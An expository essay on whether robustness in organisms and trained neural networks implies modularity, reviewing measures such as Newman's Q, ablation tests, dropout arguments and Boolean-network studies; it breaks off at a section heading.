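# Does robustness in evolved and trained systems imply modularity?

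## What do robustness and modularity mean, and how are they measured?

Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing a function when something disturbs it. Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into groups of components that interact strongly within each group and weakly between groups. Biologists, engineers and computer scientists apply both terms to living things and to artificial neural networks, which are programs built from many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from another neuron by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the results, and converts the total into a number called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well.

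Organisms and trained networks both keep working despite considerable disturbance. Some researchers infer that such systems must consist of separable parts, and could therefore be understood one part at a time. Whether this follows depends on what "robustness" and "modularity" mean, and both words are used in more than one sense.

### Robust in what, and against what?

A common definition in biology comes from the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano, for whom a robust system maintains its functions against internal and external perturbations. *Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems* points out that applying this definition requires specifying the system, the function and the perturbation, so it is incomplete to say only that a cell is robust. Ay (2020), in *Ingredients for robustness*, likewise argues that robustness always refers to a set of perturbations, in both biological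 and artificial systems.

Kitano also proposed a measure, which *Conditional robustness analysis for fragility discovery and target identification in biochemical networks* reproduces. In simplified notation it is

R = ∫ ψ(p) ζ(p) dp

Here p is a perturbation, ψ(p) is the probability that it occurs, and ζ(p) is how well the system performs the chosen function under it. R is therefore average performance, weighted by the probability of each perturbation. R can be high even if the system fails completely under some perturbations. For example, if a machine performs at 95% under mild noise, which occurs 90% of the time, and fails completely on sabotaged inputs, which occur the other 10%, then R is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.855. If an opponent chooses the perturbation, worst-case performance is a better guide than the average.

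A robust system maintains its function, though its state may change a great deal. *The bottom–up approach to defining life* uses this to distinguish robustness from homeostasis, the process by which an organism holds its internal state steady. A cyclist who shifts to a lower gear on a hill illustrates robustness, because changing the state of the bicycle keeps the cyclist moving.

Five sorts of perturbation matter for comparing organisms with neural networks.

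| Perturbation | In an organism | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the system's state | The number of copies of a protein in a cell drifts by chance | Random amounts added to the activations |
| Ordinary input changes | Food runs short, or the weather turns cold | A photograph is darker than the training pictures |
| Adversarial inputs | A cuckoo's egg resembles the host's own | Someone alters a picture slightly, in just the way that causes an error |
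| Loss of components | A stroke kills part of the brain | An experimenter switches off some neurons |
| Changes to genes or weights | A mutation alters a protein | Further training shifts the weights |

These kinds of perturbation overlap, since a mutation can destroy a gene and setting a weight to zero deletes a connection. But the distinctions matter because a system that resists one kind may not resist another. For example, three identical copies of a network that detects cats in pictures could decide by majority vote. If internal noise independently makes each copy wrong one time in ten, the vote is wrong only when at least two copies err together, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The system also still works if one copy is lost, because the other two can answer. But voting doesn't protect against a picture altered to fool the network, because the copies are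 identical and all three will give the same wrong answer.

According to a theory in biology called highly optimized tolerance, this unevenness is normal in complex life. As *Systems biology of the modified branched Entner-Doudoroff pathway in Sulfolobus solfataricus* summarizes it, more complex biological systems respond very well to certain perturbations but are susceptible to unanticipated ones, such as infections.

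### Simon's rooms and watches

Discussions of modularity usually start with Herbert Simon's essay *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and each room is divided into cubicles by partitions that insulate poorly. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, temperatures are nearly even within each room but still differ between rooms. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

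In the early hours, one can predict what happens in a room while knowing almost nothing about the neighbouring rooms. Later the neighbours matter, but only through their average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. The exact definition uses a square table of numbers, one for each pair of elements, giving how strongly one element acts on the other (for the building, how fast heat flows between two cubicles per degree of difference). The system is nearly decomposable if one can order the elements so that all the large numbers fall in square blocks along the diagonal and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small ε. Very few conceivable systems meet this condition, and fewer do as ε gets smaller, but Simon thought such systems were common in nature.

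He explained this with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

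Simon assumed a one in a hundred chance of interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus then finishes an attempt at a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 44 times in a million, and Hora completes a ten-part subassembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, about nine times in ten. Hora needs 111 subassemblies for each watch, but Tempus loses about twenty times as much work at each interruption and needs some 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. Simon concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. (An exact calculation of the expected number of steps, on the same assumptions, gives nearer 2,000.) He drew the lesson that complex things evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms on the way, though he did not want readers to take the 4,000 figure seriously as biology.

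In the last section's terms, the function that persists in the parable is the making of a watch, and the perturbation is an interruption during assembly. Whether a finished watch keeps time after losing a gear is a separate question, and Hora's would presumably stop as quickly as Tempus's.

### Parts of the wiring and parts of the work

Simon's blocks are groups of elements that act strongly on one another. Definitions of modularity often add that each block has its own function. For example, *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) defines a modular system by strong connections within subsystems and weak ones between them, then adds that the modules typically specialise in particular functions and work largely on their own. A system can have this pattern of connections without having specialised or independent modules.

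Structural and functional modularity are different properties. A system is structurally modular if its connections are dense within groups and sparse between them. It is functionally modular if damaging one part impairs one function and spares the others.

In biology, module boundaries often depend on how modules are defined. Winther (2001), in *Varieties of Modules*, distinguishes structural modules, such as individual bones, which make up a body at one moment, from developmental modules, which change as the embryo grows, and physiological modules, which biologists identify by their activity. A module of any of these kinds may serve one function, several or none. In an adult vertebrate the heart and the eye are separate structures, but in the embryo the tissue that forms the heart also helps to trigger the formation of the eye. An anatomist and an embryologist could therefore correctly divide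 the same animal into different modules.

### Measuring the wiring: Newman's Q

Structural modularity has a standard measure, Q, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004 in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. One draws the system as a network of nodes and edges, sorts the nodes into groups, and computes

Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

Σ means the sum over all groups, and m is the number of edges in the whole network. For each group, L is the number of edges with both ends inside it, and d is its total degree, which is the sum of the number of edges at each of its nodes. Every edge has two ends, so the degrees of all the nodes in the network add up to 2m.

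The first term, L/m, is the share of all edges that lie inside the group. The second is roughly the share we would expect there if we cut every edge in half and rejoined the halves at random. Newman explains in *Modularity and community structure in networks* why the subtraction is necessary. A good grouping has fewer edges between groups than chance would produce. If we only minimized the number of edges between groups, we would put every node in a single group, which leaves no edges between groups but tells us nothing.

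For example, two triangles joined by one edge have m = 7 edges in total. If each triangle is a group, then each group has L = 3 and d = 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, because the node at the end of the bridge has three edges and the other two nodes have two. Each group contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.429 − 0.25 = 0.179, so Q is about 0.36. No other grouping of these six nodes scores higher. Putting them all into one group gives 0, and swapping the two bridge nodes between the groups gives −0.21.

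Researchers usually search by computer for the grouping with the highest Q and use that score as the network's modularity. With k groups, the score cannot exceed 1 − 1/k, so two groups can reach at most 0.5. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, report that the groups are usually real modules when Q is above 0.3 to 0.4. Newman and Girvan found that networks with strong communities typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

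These thresholds can mislead because Q subtracts what chance would give for a fixed grouping, while a search tries enormous numbers of groupings and picks out whatever clumps happen to exist. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* showed that even random networks can score high for this reason, by an amount that depends on their density. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, set out the theory for large networks in which every possible edge appears with the same probability. If nodes have on average one edge or fewer, the best score is close to 1, because the network consists of many small, disconnected pieces. As the average number of edges per node grows, the best score shrinks towards zero in proportion to one over the square root of that number. A Q of 0.4 could therefore be strong evidence of modularity in a dense network but no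 evidence in a sparse one. It should be compared with the scores of the best groupings of random networks of similar size and density. Random groupings of the same network are not a useful baseline, because they score below zero on average and nearly any grouping a search finds will beat them.

Maximizing Q can also merge small modules in large networks. Fortunato and Barthélemy's example is a ring of 30 cliques (groups in which every node connects to every other), with five nodes in each clique and a single edge from each clique to the next. Most people would see each clique as a module, and that grouping scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring cliques into pairs scores 0.888, so a search for the highest Q returns the pairs. The same thing happens to the two triangles if they are an isolated piece of a larger network. Once the whole network has 25 edges or more, the best grouping puts all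 six nodes in one module, although none of their own seven edges has changed. If the bridge between the triangles is removed, the best grouping separates them again.

McDiarmid and Skerman point out that the modularity score is robust to deleting a single edge, which always changes it by less than 2/m, a tiny amount in a large network. But the deletion can change which grouping scores best, and the grouping matters more to anyone using Q to divide a network into parts.

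The most serious limitation of Q is that it measures only wiring. The two triangles would still have Q = 0.36 if the left one did all the work, or if both did the same work. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tested how well wiring predicts what each module does in a toy setting. The networks had two modules of 25 neurons each, and each module received a picture of one handwritten digit. Each module had to recognise its own digit and needed roughly one bit of information from the other module: whether the two digits had the same parity. This task favours dividing the labour about as strongly as any task could. Béna and Goodman then varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present, which determines the modularity, Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)).

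Even with Q above 0.4, where fewer than one in nine of the possible connections between modules exist, the modules specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5, and three different ways of measuring it agreed. The experiment shows that we cannot infer specialisation from wiring alone, but the networks were tiny and the task artificial, so it does not show how often the two fail to match in other systems.

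### Measuring the work: the double ablation test

Functional modularity is a matter of degree. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a system shows functional specialisation if a function consistently recruits only one sub-component, and counts as modular if the specialisation is very pronounced. An experimenter has to interfere with the system to find out whether it meets these criteria.

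The standard interference is ablation, which means removing or silencing a component to see what the system loses. Suppose an experimenter suspects that a system uses separate groups of components for two tasks, A and B. She silences the first group, measures performance on both tasks, restores the group, and repeats the process with the second. If silencing the first group ruins performance on A but leaves B intact, and silencing the second does the reverse, the two groups are functionally modular with respect to these tasks. Neuropsychologists, who look for this pattern in patients with brain injuries, call it a double dissociation.

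Showing that tasks A and B rely on separate modules takes two ablations, one that ruins A and spares B and one that does the opposite. With only the first, A may simply be harder, so that any damage would show there first. A tired adult makes mistakes in long division before making mistakes in counting, but that isn't evidence of a separate division module. The second ablation rules out difficulty as the explanation.

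When functions are entangled, meaning that they share components, each ablation hurts both tasks, and the test correctly shows no modules. Redundancy can make the test misleading. If either of two groups can do task A, silencing only one of them changes nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it has no part in A. Silencing groups in pairs would reveal the redundancy, but 100 groups make 4,950 pairs. Béna and Goodman cite work showing that single-lesion experiments, including double dissociations, can be insufficient or even misleading about causes. They still regard ablation as a central tool, and they use it alongside a second test, in which they train a separate small network to identify a digit from the activity of one module.

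### Simple pieces without separate parts

A system is decomposable if it can be explained through simpler pieces. Modules are one kind of piece, but there are others. When a loudspeaker plays a chord, the whole cone moves for every note, and no region produces only the C or only the E. Removing part of the cone would spoil all the notes. Yet the motion is a sum of simple vibrations, one set for each note, and a standard calculation recovers these vibrations.

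Simon thought complex systems that lack a hierarchy of parts might largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because following all the interactions of their elements would exceed human memory and powers of calculation. He left open how far the world is hierarchic and how far we just notice the parts of it that are. But he also observed that changing how we describe something can reveal a simplicity that the original description hides, as when we replace the series 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 with the rule "add 2". The loudspeaker is an example, and neural networks may be another.

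Many researchers look for pieces of a neural network called features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of fur in a picture. The network often represents a feature as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. In the simplest arrangement, each neuron would represent one feature, but a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons are expected under superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can represent three features with the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present at a time, the activations identify it unambiguously. If all three are present at equal strength, the activations cancel to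 zero, so the scheme suits features that seldom occur together. Silencing the first neuron erases the first feature and weakens the other two. Silencing the second leaves the first feature intact but makes the other two indistinguishable.

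## Why would anyone infer modules from robustness?

The reasoning from robustness to modules, and from modules to understanding, has five steps:

1. Parts of a system fail, or something disturbs them.
2. Trouble in one part spreads to others along the connections between them.
3. Natural selection or training therefore removes the connections that the system can do without.
4. What remains is modules: groups of parts with dense connections inside and few between.
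5. People can understand a modular system one module at a time.

All five are empirical claims, though the fourth is partly mathematical. The first is safe to assume for organisms, because their cells die and their proteins misfold. It is less obvious for artificial networks, which seldom lose a neuron by accident. Their disturbances have to come from elsewhere, such as noise that engineers add during training.

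Whether isolation helps depends on whether the system is still useful when some of its parts stop. Suppose a system has 100 parts, each with its own job, and each part independently has a 1% chance of breaking down on a given day. If a breakdown spreads to every part, the whole system stops on 63% of days. If the parts form ten isolated groups of ten, each group stops on 9.6% of days, so the system loses about a tenth of its work on average. But if the system is useless unless all ten groups are running, isolation doesn't help, because at least one group still stops on 63% of days.

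Connections can also make a system more reliable. Suppose each of the 100 parts has a spare with the same connections, which takes over before any trouble spreads. A job now fails only if both the part and its spare break down, and the system does all 100 jobs on 99% of days. This is the most reliable of the three designs, and it has about four times as many connections as the original. Most of them look unnecessary until something breaks, so selection for robustness might preserve connections that the argument expects it to remove. Frank suggests in *The evolutionary paradox of robustness, genome overwiring, and analogies with deep learning* that something similar happened in evolution. Genes regulate one another through denser networks than one might expect. Frank proposes that protection at the level of the whole system lets errors build up in the components, which may account for some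 of this complexity.

Even if selection removes connections, the resulting network may be sparse without being modular. A ring of 100 nodes, each joined only to its two neighbours, has few connections and no natural place to divide it. Yet dividing it into ten arcs of ten nodes gives a value of 0.8 for Newman's modularity Q.

The step from modules to understanding has the most distinguished history. Simon illustrated why separable parts help with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who can only test whole combinations needs fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one by one, in about 500 attempts. Someone studying a system gets the same advantage if they can study its parts separately. But Béna and Goodman's experiment showed that groups that look separate in the wiring may hardly specialise.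 A single module of a million neurons could also be as hard to understand as an undivided network.

### Ants and dropout

*Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization* (2022), a blog post that its author labels exploratory, makes the argument most directly. Regularization techniques help a network do well on examples outside its training data. One of them, dropout, switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. The author compares dropout to life in an ant colony, where ants die all the time. Colonies have specialists in nursing, foraging and fighting, but also all-rounders that can do any of these jobs in an emergency.

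The author thinks the best design depends on the failure rate. If about 95% of modules fail, they should be interchangeable generalists. If about 30% fail, they should specialise moderately and be able to cover for one another. If none ever fail, they should specialise as far as possible, but then they depend on one another so heavily that the borders between them disappear. The author concludes that "redundant systems have to be modular", so pressure towards redundancy produces modularity.

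The conclusion doesn't follow. The ant argument assumes modules and is about how much their abilities should overlap, so it can't explain where modules come from. And the interchangeable modules at the 95% failure rate aren't functionally modular. Silencing one impairs no particular function, because the others can do everything it did.

Readers raised two further problems in the replies. One asked why extreme specialisation wouldn't produce more modules, each with a narrow task. The author answered that when the goal is fixed and nothing fails, an optimizer keeps adding connections that improve performance and blur the boundaries between modules. Another reader asked whether dropout simply penalises connections. The author agreed that it might, but said the same reasoning could also predict the opposite, because a neuron could form more connections to earlier neurons in case it lost a critical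 one, as in the spare-parts design. Only experiments can settle which effect is stronger.

The post also attributes modularity to L1 and L2 regularization, which penalise large weights. These penalties discourage connections whether or not anything fails, so any modules they produce are evidence about the effects of penalising connections rather than the effects of robustness.

### Electrodes in the brain

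Quintin Pope's *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021) is more about understanding than about modules. Pope imagines that an alien gives investigators a collection of AI systems, some about as smart as a rat and others as a person. The investigators have only 1960s technology and cannot copy or pause the systems. They can put at most ten electrodes into each one, and every electrode is much larger than the circuits it touches. Brain researchers working under similar limits learned more than the slow progress on artificial networks would lead one to expect. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that electrically stimulating certain regions of a rat's brain rewarded the rat, and in 1963 Robert Heath showed similar results in humans.

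Pope offers four possible explanations for why neuroscience did so well: larger or more robust networks may be easier to interpret, brains may be easier to interpret than artificial networks of the same size, the results may be less impressive than they seem, or neuroscience may have had advantages such as more total effort. Only the first involves robustness, and the argument for it is about polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept. A larger network trained on more varied data plausibly has fewer of these neurons, because it has room to represent concepts separately and because mixing concepts may cause errors when two occur together. This argument is about spare capacity and unusual inputs, and it gives no reason to expect that a network that survives the loss of neurons is easier to interpret.

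Pope takes the opposite view of that kind of robustness, and calls dropout very bad for interpretability. If dropout silences each neuron 10% of the time, a network that stores the concept "tree" in one neuron loses the concept 10% of the time. If the network stores it in three neurons, any one of which is enough, it loses the concept only when all three are off, which happens 0.1% of the time (0.1³). Dropout therefore favors spreading each concept over several neurons. Pope's argument is compatible with the regularization post if dropout separates large groups of neurons while spreading concepts within each group, but then the modules would not make individual neurons any easier to understand.

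One reader replied that brains are a poor guide to artificial networks. A brain has to survive blows to the head and parasites that try to control it, so its functions must be hard to suppress, which takes a lot of redundancy. The reader thought this redundancy explains why simply putting an electrode in the right area works. The reader added that safety takes priority over performance in brains, whereas optimization compresses artificial networks into a form that is hard to interpret. Pope answered that dropout and other training noise disrupt artificial networks far more often than blows disrupt brains, and that researchers had reversibly switched off learned fear in mice. Pope added that if safety does work against compression, more reliable AI systems should be easier to interpret.

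A second reader objected that the reward regions only roughly match the human concept of reward, and that the mismatch could be disastrous for anyone relying on the match to control a superhuman AI. The electrode results are also incomplete evidence for modules, because they show that stimulating a region strongly affects reward, but not that the region does nothing else or that reward depends on it alone.

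### Changing environments and noisy cells

John Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity* (2019) reaches a similarly optimistic conclusion by considering the environment. Organisms look modular, while the products of simulated evolution are usually a mess. Wentworth follows the biologist Uri Alon, who with Nadav Kashtan evolved modular circuits by repeatedly changing one piece of the goal. Natural environments may also change one piece of the goal at a time. A new habitat can change an animal's food without changing how it needs to breathe, so digestion and breathing evolve as separate systems. Wentworth's counterexample to modularity in organisms is the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in every cell. Its job hardly ever changes, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. He had seen only qualitative evidence that changing environments explain modularity in nature.

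Wentworth does argue from robustness in *Book Review* (2019), about Alon's textbook on biological circuits. One example concerns how a cell senses a chemical outside it. The number of receptors on its surface varies by chance, and in a simple circuit 20% more receptors would register as a 20% stronger signal. Cells avoid this because each receptor switches a messenger molecule inside the cell both on and off. If there are R receptors and T messenger molecules, X of which are on, then in simplified form

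rate of switching on = aR(T − X)

rate of switching off = bRX

where a and b depend on the signal outside. The rates balance when X = aT/(a + b), which does not contain R. The number of receptors therefore affects how fast the cell reaches the right level but not the level itself.

Few designs can do this, and Wentworth concludes that working robustly "forces the use of a handful of understandable structures". These structures are small, recurring circuits, and they need not be modules. In the receptor example, R cancels only because the same receptors switch the messenger both on and off. If separate sets of receptors did these jobs, chance differences between the sets would distort the signal. The robustness depends on the two functions sharing receptors, yet a few lines of algebra explain how the circuit works.

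A reader objected that a textbook covers the mechanisms biologists already understand, so it is weak evidence about the rest. Wentworth replied that a mechanism nobody has explained yet may still be explicable, and that the main evidence that a system is opaque would be people trying and failing to understand it. Another reader suspected that the known networks look simpler than the real ones because loops and complex connections are harder to detect.

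### Room to move the weights

A more mathematical version concerns free directions, which are ways of changing a network's weights without changing what the network does. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq et al., 2024) studies these. Suppose a network's error is w₁²w₂² and both weights are zero. Changing either weight alone leaves the error at zero, but changing both to 1 raises it to 1, so once one weight has changed, the other is no longer free. This cannot happen between two modules that do not interact, so the number of free directions they have together is the sum of the numbers they have separately.

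Training tends to favour solutions with more freedom of this kind, so all else equal it should favour modules. This is an argument from robustness to weight changes. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the argument could fail if real networks have no modular solutions with low error, or if modularity reduces freedom in some other way. They also leave open how much freedom comes from changing the connections between modules, so they do not conclude that more modular networks reliably have more freedom overall.

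### The opposite inference

In *Robustness and Modularity*, Boone reconstructs the philosopher Sandra Mitchell's argument from robustness to a lack of modularity. Geneticists often disable a gene and see no change in the organism. Mitchell infers that the rest of the system has reorganised itself, so that interfering with one causal relationship has altered others. She concludes that such systems are not modular, meaning that one cannot change their causal relationships independently.

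Boone replies that feedback often explains the same results. If someone opens a window in a heated house, the thermostat keeps the boiler running for longer and the temperature hardly changes, but the rule by which the thermostat controls the boiler stays the same. An investigator could still disconnect the thermostat and study the boiler alone. Boone's defence doesn't justify inferring modules from robustness, because a system can have independently changeable causal relationships and still be densely wired throughout. Boone also cites the philosopher William Wimsatt's older objection to Simon that the parts of complex systems typically interact so much that their functions overlap, which makes the systems hard to divide into a hierarchy of modules.

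### Three claims and a converse

"Robustness implies modularity" can mean at least three things, and all of them differ from the claim that modules make systems robust.

| Claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Every robust system is modular | One system that keeps a named function under a named perturbation and has no modules |
| Most robust systems are modular | A representative sample of robust systems in which half or fewer are modular |
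| Pressure for robustness pushes systems towards modules | Experiments that add the pressure, change nothing else, and find no rise in modularity |
| Modules make systems robust (the converse) | Modular and non-modular systems that do the same task, with the modular ones no more robust |

Wentworth describes how the ribosome keeps its error rate low despite molecular noise by waiting long enough for wrongly bound molecules to fall off. If he is also right that the ribosome is not modular, it is a counterexample to the claim that all robust systems are modular.

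Whether most robust systems are modular depends on which systems one counts, and even if most are, robustness need not be the cause. *Modularity "for free" in genome architecture?* reports models in which modules appear without fine-tuning by natural selection. Organisms could therefore be robust and modular for unrelated reasons. A useful test would compare robust systems with fragile ones of similar size and density.

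Isolated counterexamples do not refute the claim about pressure. If exposure to failures raised the share of modular networks from 5% to 10%, the pressure would be real, even though 90% of the robust networks would still not be modular. The arguments from dropout and from free directions support at most this claim. The claim can be true for one perturbation and false for another, so anyone testing it has to specify the perturbation.

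Evidence that modules make a system robust is easy to mistake for evidence that robust systems have modules. Watertight compartments keep a damaged ship afloat, but a solid wooden surfboard with a hole in it also floats, and it has no compartments. Salatiello suggests that modules might help because they contain local failures and filter out information irrelevant to their own task. Experimental results are mixed. In *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks* (2024), modular networks withstood changes to their connections better than non-modular ones, but were more sensitive to changes in their neurons' timescales, which govern how quickly each neuron responds. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that networks with larger modules better withstood changes to their connections, and attributed this to greater redundancy inside the modules, which is a different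 mechanism from containing failures at the boundaries. In *Modular networks emerge from multiconstraint optimization*, dividing a random network into modules made it less stable, so a small disturbance was more likely to grow.

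## Do robustness and modularity rise and fall together?

The simplest way to look for a link between robustness and modularity is to measure both in the same systems and see whether they correlate. Researchers have done this in model metabolisms, models of gene regulation, living cells and trained neural networks. They found positive correlations in some cases and negative ones in others, sometimes within a single study.

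### Changing the disturbance

Holme (2011), in *Metabolic Robustness and Network Modularity*, used a computer model of metabolism, the chemical reactions that keep an organism alive. The model generates artificial reaction systems in which most reactions stay within a group of chemicals and the rest cross between groups. Fewer crossings give a higher Newman's Q, so Holme could set the modularity and measure robustness. In each run, Holme let the chemical concentrations settle, disturbed the system, and let them settle again. The system counted as robust if the concentrations returned close to their values before the disturbance.

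Some runs changed the concentrations of certain metabolites, the chemicals that take part in metabolism. Other runs replaced some reactions with new ones, to imitate a cell that has started making different enzymes (the proteins that drive particular reactions). Holme averaged over more than 500 systems at each setting.

| Disturbance | Metabolites measured | Robustness as modularity increases |
|---|---|---|
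| Concentrations change throughout the system | All | Rises |
| Concentrations change in one module | All | Stays about the same |
| Concentrations change, in one module or throughout | Only those disturbed | Falls |
| New reactions replace old ones, in one module or throughout | All, or only those directly affected | Falls |

Higher modularity helped only against widespread changes in concentration, and only when Holme measured the whole system. Holme suggests that each module absorbs its own share of such a disturbance because the flows between modules are too weak to spread it. But weak flows also mean that disturbed metabolites pass the change on to fewer others, so they end up further from their starting concentrations. Replacing reactions can change the links between modules, and each link matters more when there are few of them. The model leaves out the cell's control of its enzymes,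 so real metabolism may behave differently.

In trained networks, too, the link between modularity and robustness depends on the disturbance. *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks* found that modular recurrent networks withstood changes to their connections better than non-modular ones, but withstood changes to their neurons' timescales worse. Neurons in a recurrent network feed back into one another, so the network can remember earlier inputs. Each network read a string of zeros and ones and had to determine whether the last N digits contained an odd number of ones. The modular networks gained a new module each time N went up by one, while the non-modular networks used a single pool of neurons throughout.

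The modular and non-modular networks also differed in size and training. *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks* matched them by number of trainable parameters, which left the modular ones with many more neurons. By N = 30, a network with 15 neurons per module had 435 neurons, and its non-modular counterpart had 91. Training also froze each module once it had learned its task, but kept adjusting the entire non-modular network. Either difference might explain some of the extra robustness. In the modular networks, noise did more damage to the connections between modules than to those within them. Each module fed the next, so the damage built up along the chain.

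*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* shows that robustness can vary a great deal without any change in how a network divides into modules. All its networks were chains of modules, so it did not compare them with non-modular ones. Module size affected robustness, as mentioned earlier. When the modules were small, networks that got the connections between modules from a small generator network were more robust than networks that learned each connection directly.

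### Deciding what counts as survival

Most of the negative results come from Boolean networks, which are simplified models of how genes or proteins control one another. Each gene is either on or off, and at every step a rule determines its state from the states of the genes that act on it. Eventually the network settles into an attractor, which is either a fixed state or a repeating cycle. Biologists often interpret each attractor as a stable kind of cell behaviour.

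In 2013 Tran and Kwon reported that among signalling networks, which relay messages inside cells, the more modular ones tended to be less robust. Truong, Tran and Kwon (2016), in *MORO*, repeated the analysis with 6,400 random Boolean networks. They measured a network's robustness as the share of single-gene flips after which it still reached the same attractor, and found that robustness fell as modularity rose.

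Maps of two real signalling networks fitted the trend. One, with 5,443 genes, had a modularity of 0.55 and a robustness of 0.75. The other, with 754 proteins, had a higher modularity (0.73) and a lower robustness (0.68). But the smaller network has about two interactions per protein, while the larger has about seven per gene. Sparse networks tend to have a higher Q even when they are random, so density could account for some of the difference in modularity.

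To explain the trend, Truong and colleagues measured damage inside the flipped gene's module separately from damage elsewhere. Genes in a module act strongly on one another, so flipping one does the most damage to its neighbours in the module. This local damage was worse in more modular networks, but damage elsewhere did not increase with modularity.

The overall score doesn't reflect this difference, because it requires the attractor of the entire network to stay the same. A flip that permanently changes one gene counts as much as a flip that changes all of them, even if modules kept the damage from spreading. This suits an organism that dies if any module changes its behaviour, but it is too strict for one that can manage with most of its modules intact.

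Studies of node removal instead call a network robust if the surviving nodes still form one large connected piece. *Modularity affects the robustness of scale-free model and real-world social networks* (2020) reports that Facebook networks with higher Q are less robust in this sense. When few links join the modules, losing the nodes at the ends of those links can cut off whole modules. How much this matters again depends on whether the modules need one another.

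A network can also stay connected after its modules have stopped working. *Robustness and modular structure in networks* (2011) treated a module as failed once too few of its members remained, for example fewer than 70%. It applied random failures to a metabolic network, a protein network, a set of web pages and a map of brain activity. The working modules became disconnected from one another while the individual nodes still formed a connected network. Checking only whether the nodes were connected would therefore have overstated how robust these networks were.

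### Choosing which networks to compare

Kadelka, Wheeler and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity of biological systems*, measured robustness in nearly the same way as Truong and colleagues but reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They generated 50,000 Boolean networks of 60 genes for each number of modules from one to six. Among networks with the same number of attractors, those with more modules were more robust on average.

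A network with only one attractor is perfectly robust by this measure because it always ends up there. Each additional attractor makes it easier for a flip to send the network to a different one. Kadelka and colleagues also found that networks with more modules had more attractors on average. Wang and Albert, in *Effects of community structure on the dynamics of random threshold networks*, likewise found more attractors in highly modular networks.

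Modular networks can therefore be more robust than non-modular ones at every number of attractors and still be less robust on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that modular networks keep their attractor after 90% of flips if they have two attractors and 75% if they have ten, while non-modular networks do so after 88% and 70%. If 80% of the modular networks have ten attractors and the rest have two, while 80% of the non-modular networks have two and the rest have ten, the modular networks average 78% and the non-modular ones 84%.

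The fairer comparison depends on whether the extra attractors are useful. Kadelka and colleagues argue that organisms need several stable behaviours, so it makes sense to compare the robustness of designs with the same number of attractors. If the extra attractors have no use, the overall average is the better guide.

Kadelka and colleagues also define modules differently from Newman. They group genes into a module if each can influence every other, directly or through a chain, and no further gene can join without breaking this rule. Influence between modules therefore runs only one way, so a disturbance can't travel back upstream, which may be why these modules help. Two dense clusters joined by one arrow in each direction would be a single module by this definition, although a search for the highest Q could separate them. Only 30 of 122 published models of real biological networks contained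 more than one module with at least two genes, perhaps partly because researchers prefer to model one function at a time.

Truong and Kwon (2017), in *Investigation on changes of modularity and robustness by edge-removal mutations*, made small changes to each network instead of comparing very different ones. They randomly deleted between 1% and 5% of the interactions in three real signalling networks of 60 to 139 genes, 5,000 times at each rate. This time a network counted as robust if it kept its attractor when they inverted one gene's rule.

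Modularity and robustness both rose on average, but the deletions that raised modularity most tended to raise robustness least, or to lower it. In the smallest network, the correlation between the two changes was about −0.33, a modest link in which either change accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other.

Truong and Kwon traced some of this opposition to which interactions were deleted. Deleting those that lay on many of the shortest routes through the network tended to raise modularity and lower robustness. Such interactions often connect modules, so deleting them makes the modules more distinct but may also remove something the network needs. Modularity may have risen on average partly because deleting any interaction makes the network sparser.

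Splitting a network into modules can help one kind of network and harm another, even with the same disturbance and the same measure. As mentioned earlier, dividing a random network into modules made small disturbances more likely to grow. *Modular networks emerge from multiconstraint optimization* found the reverse for star networks, in which one hub connects to every other node. In a star of N nodes, the destabilising effect of the connections grows roughly as √N. Dividing the star into m smaller stars with linked hubs reduces this to about √(N/m), so four modules halve the effect.

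A random network gains little from being divided into modules because it has no large hub to break up. Division also adds a risk, because the whole network is unstable if any one module is. If four modules each had an independent 10% chance of being unstable, the network would have a 34% chance of being unstable.

### Cancer and yeast

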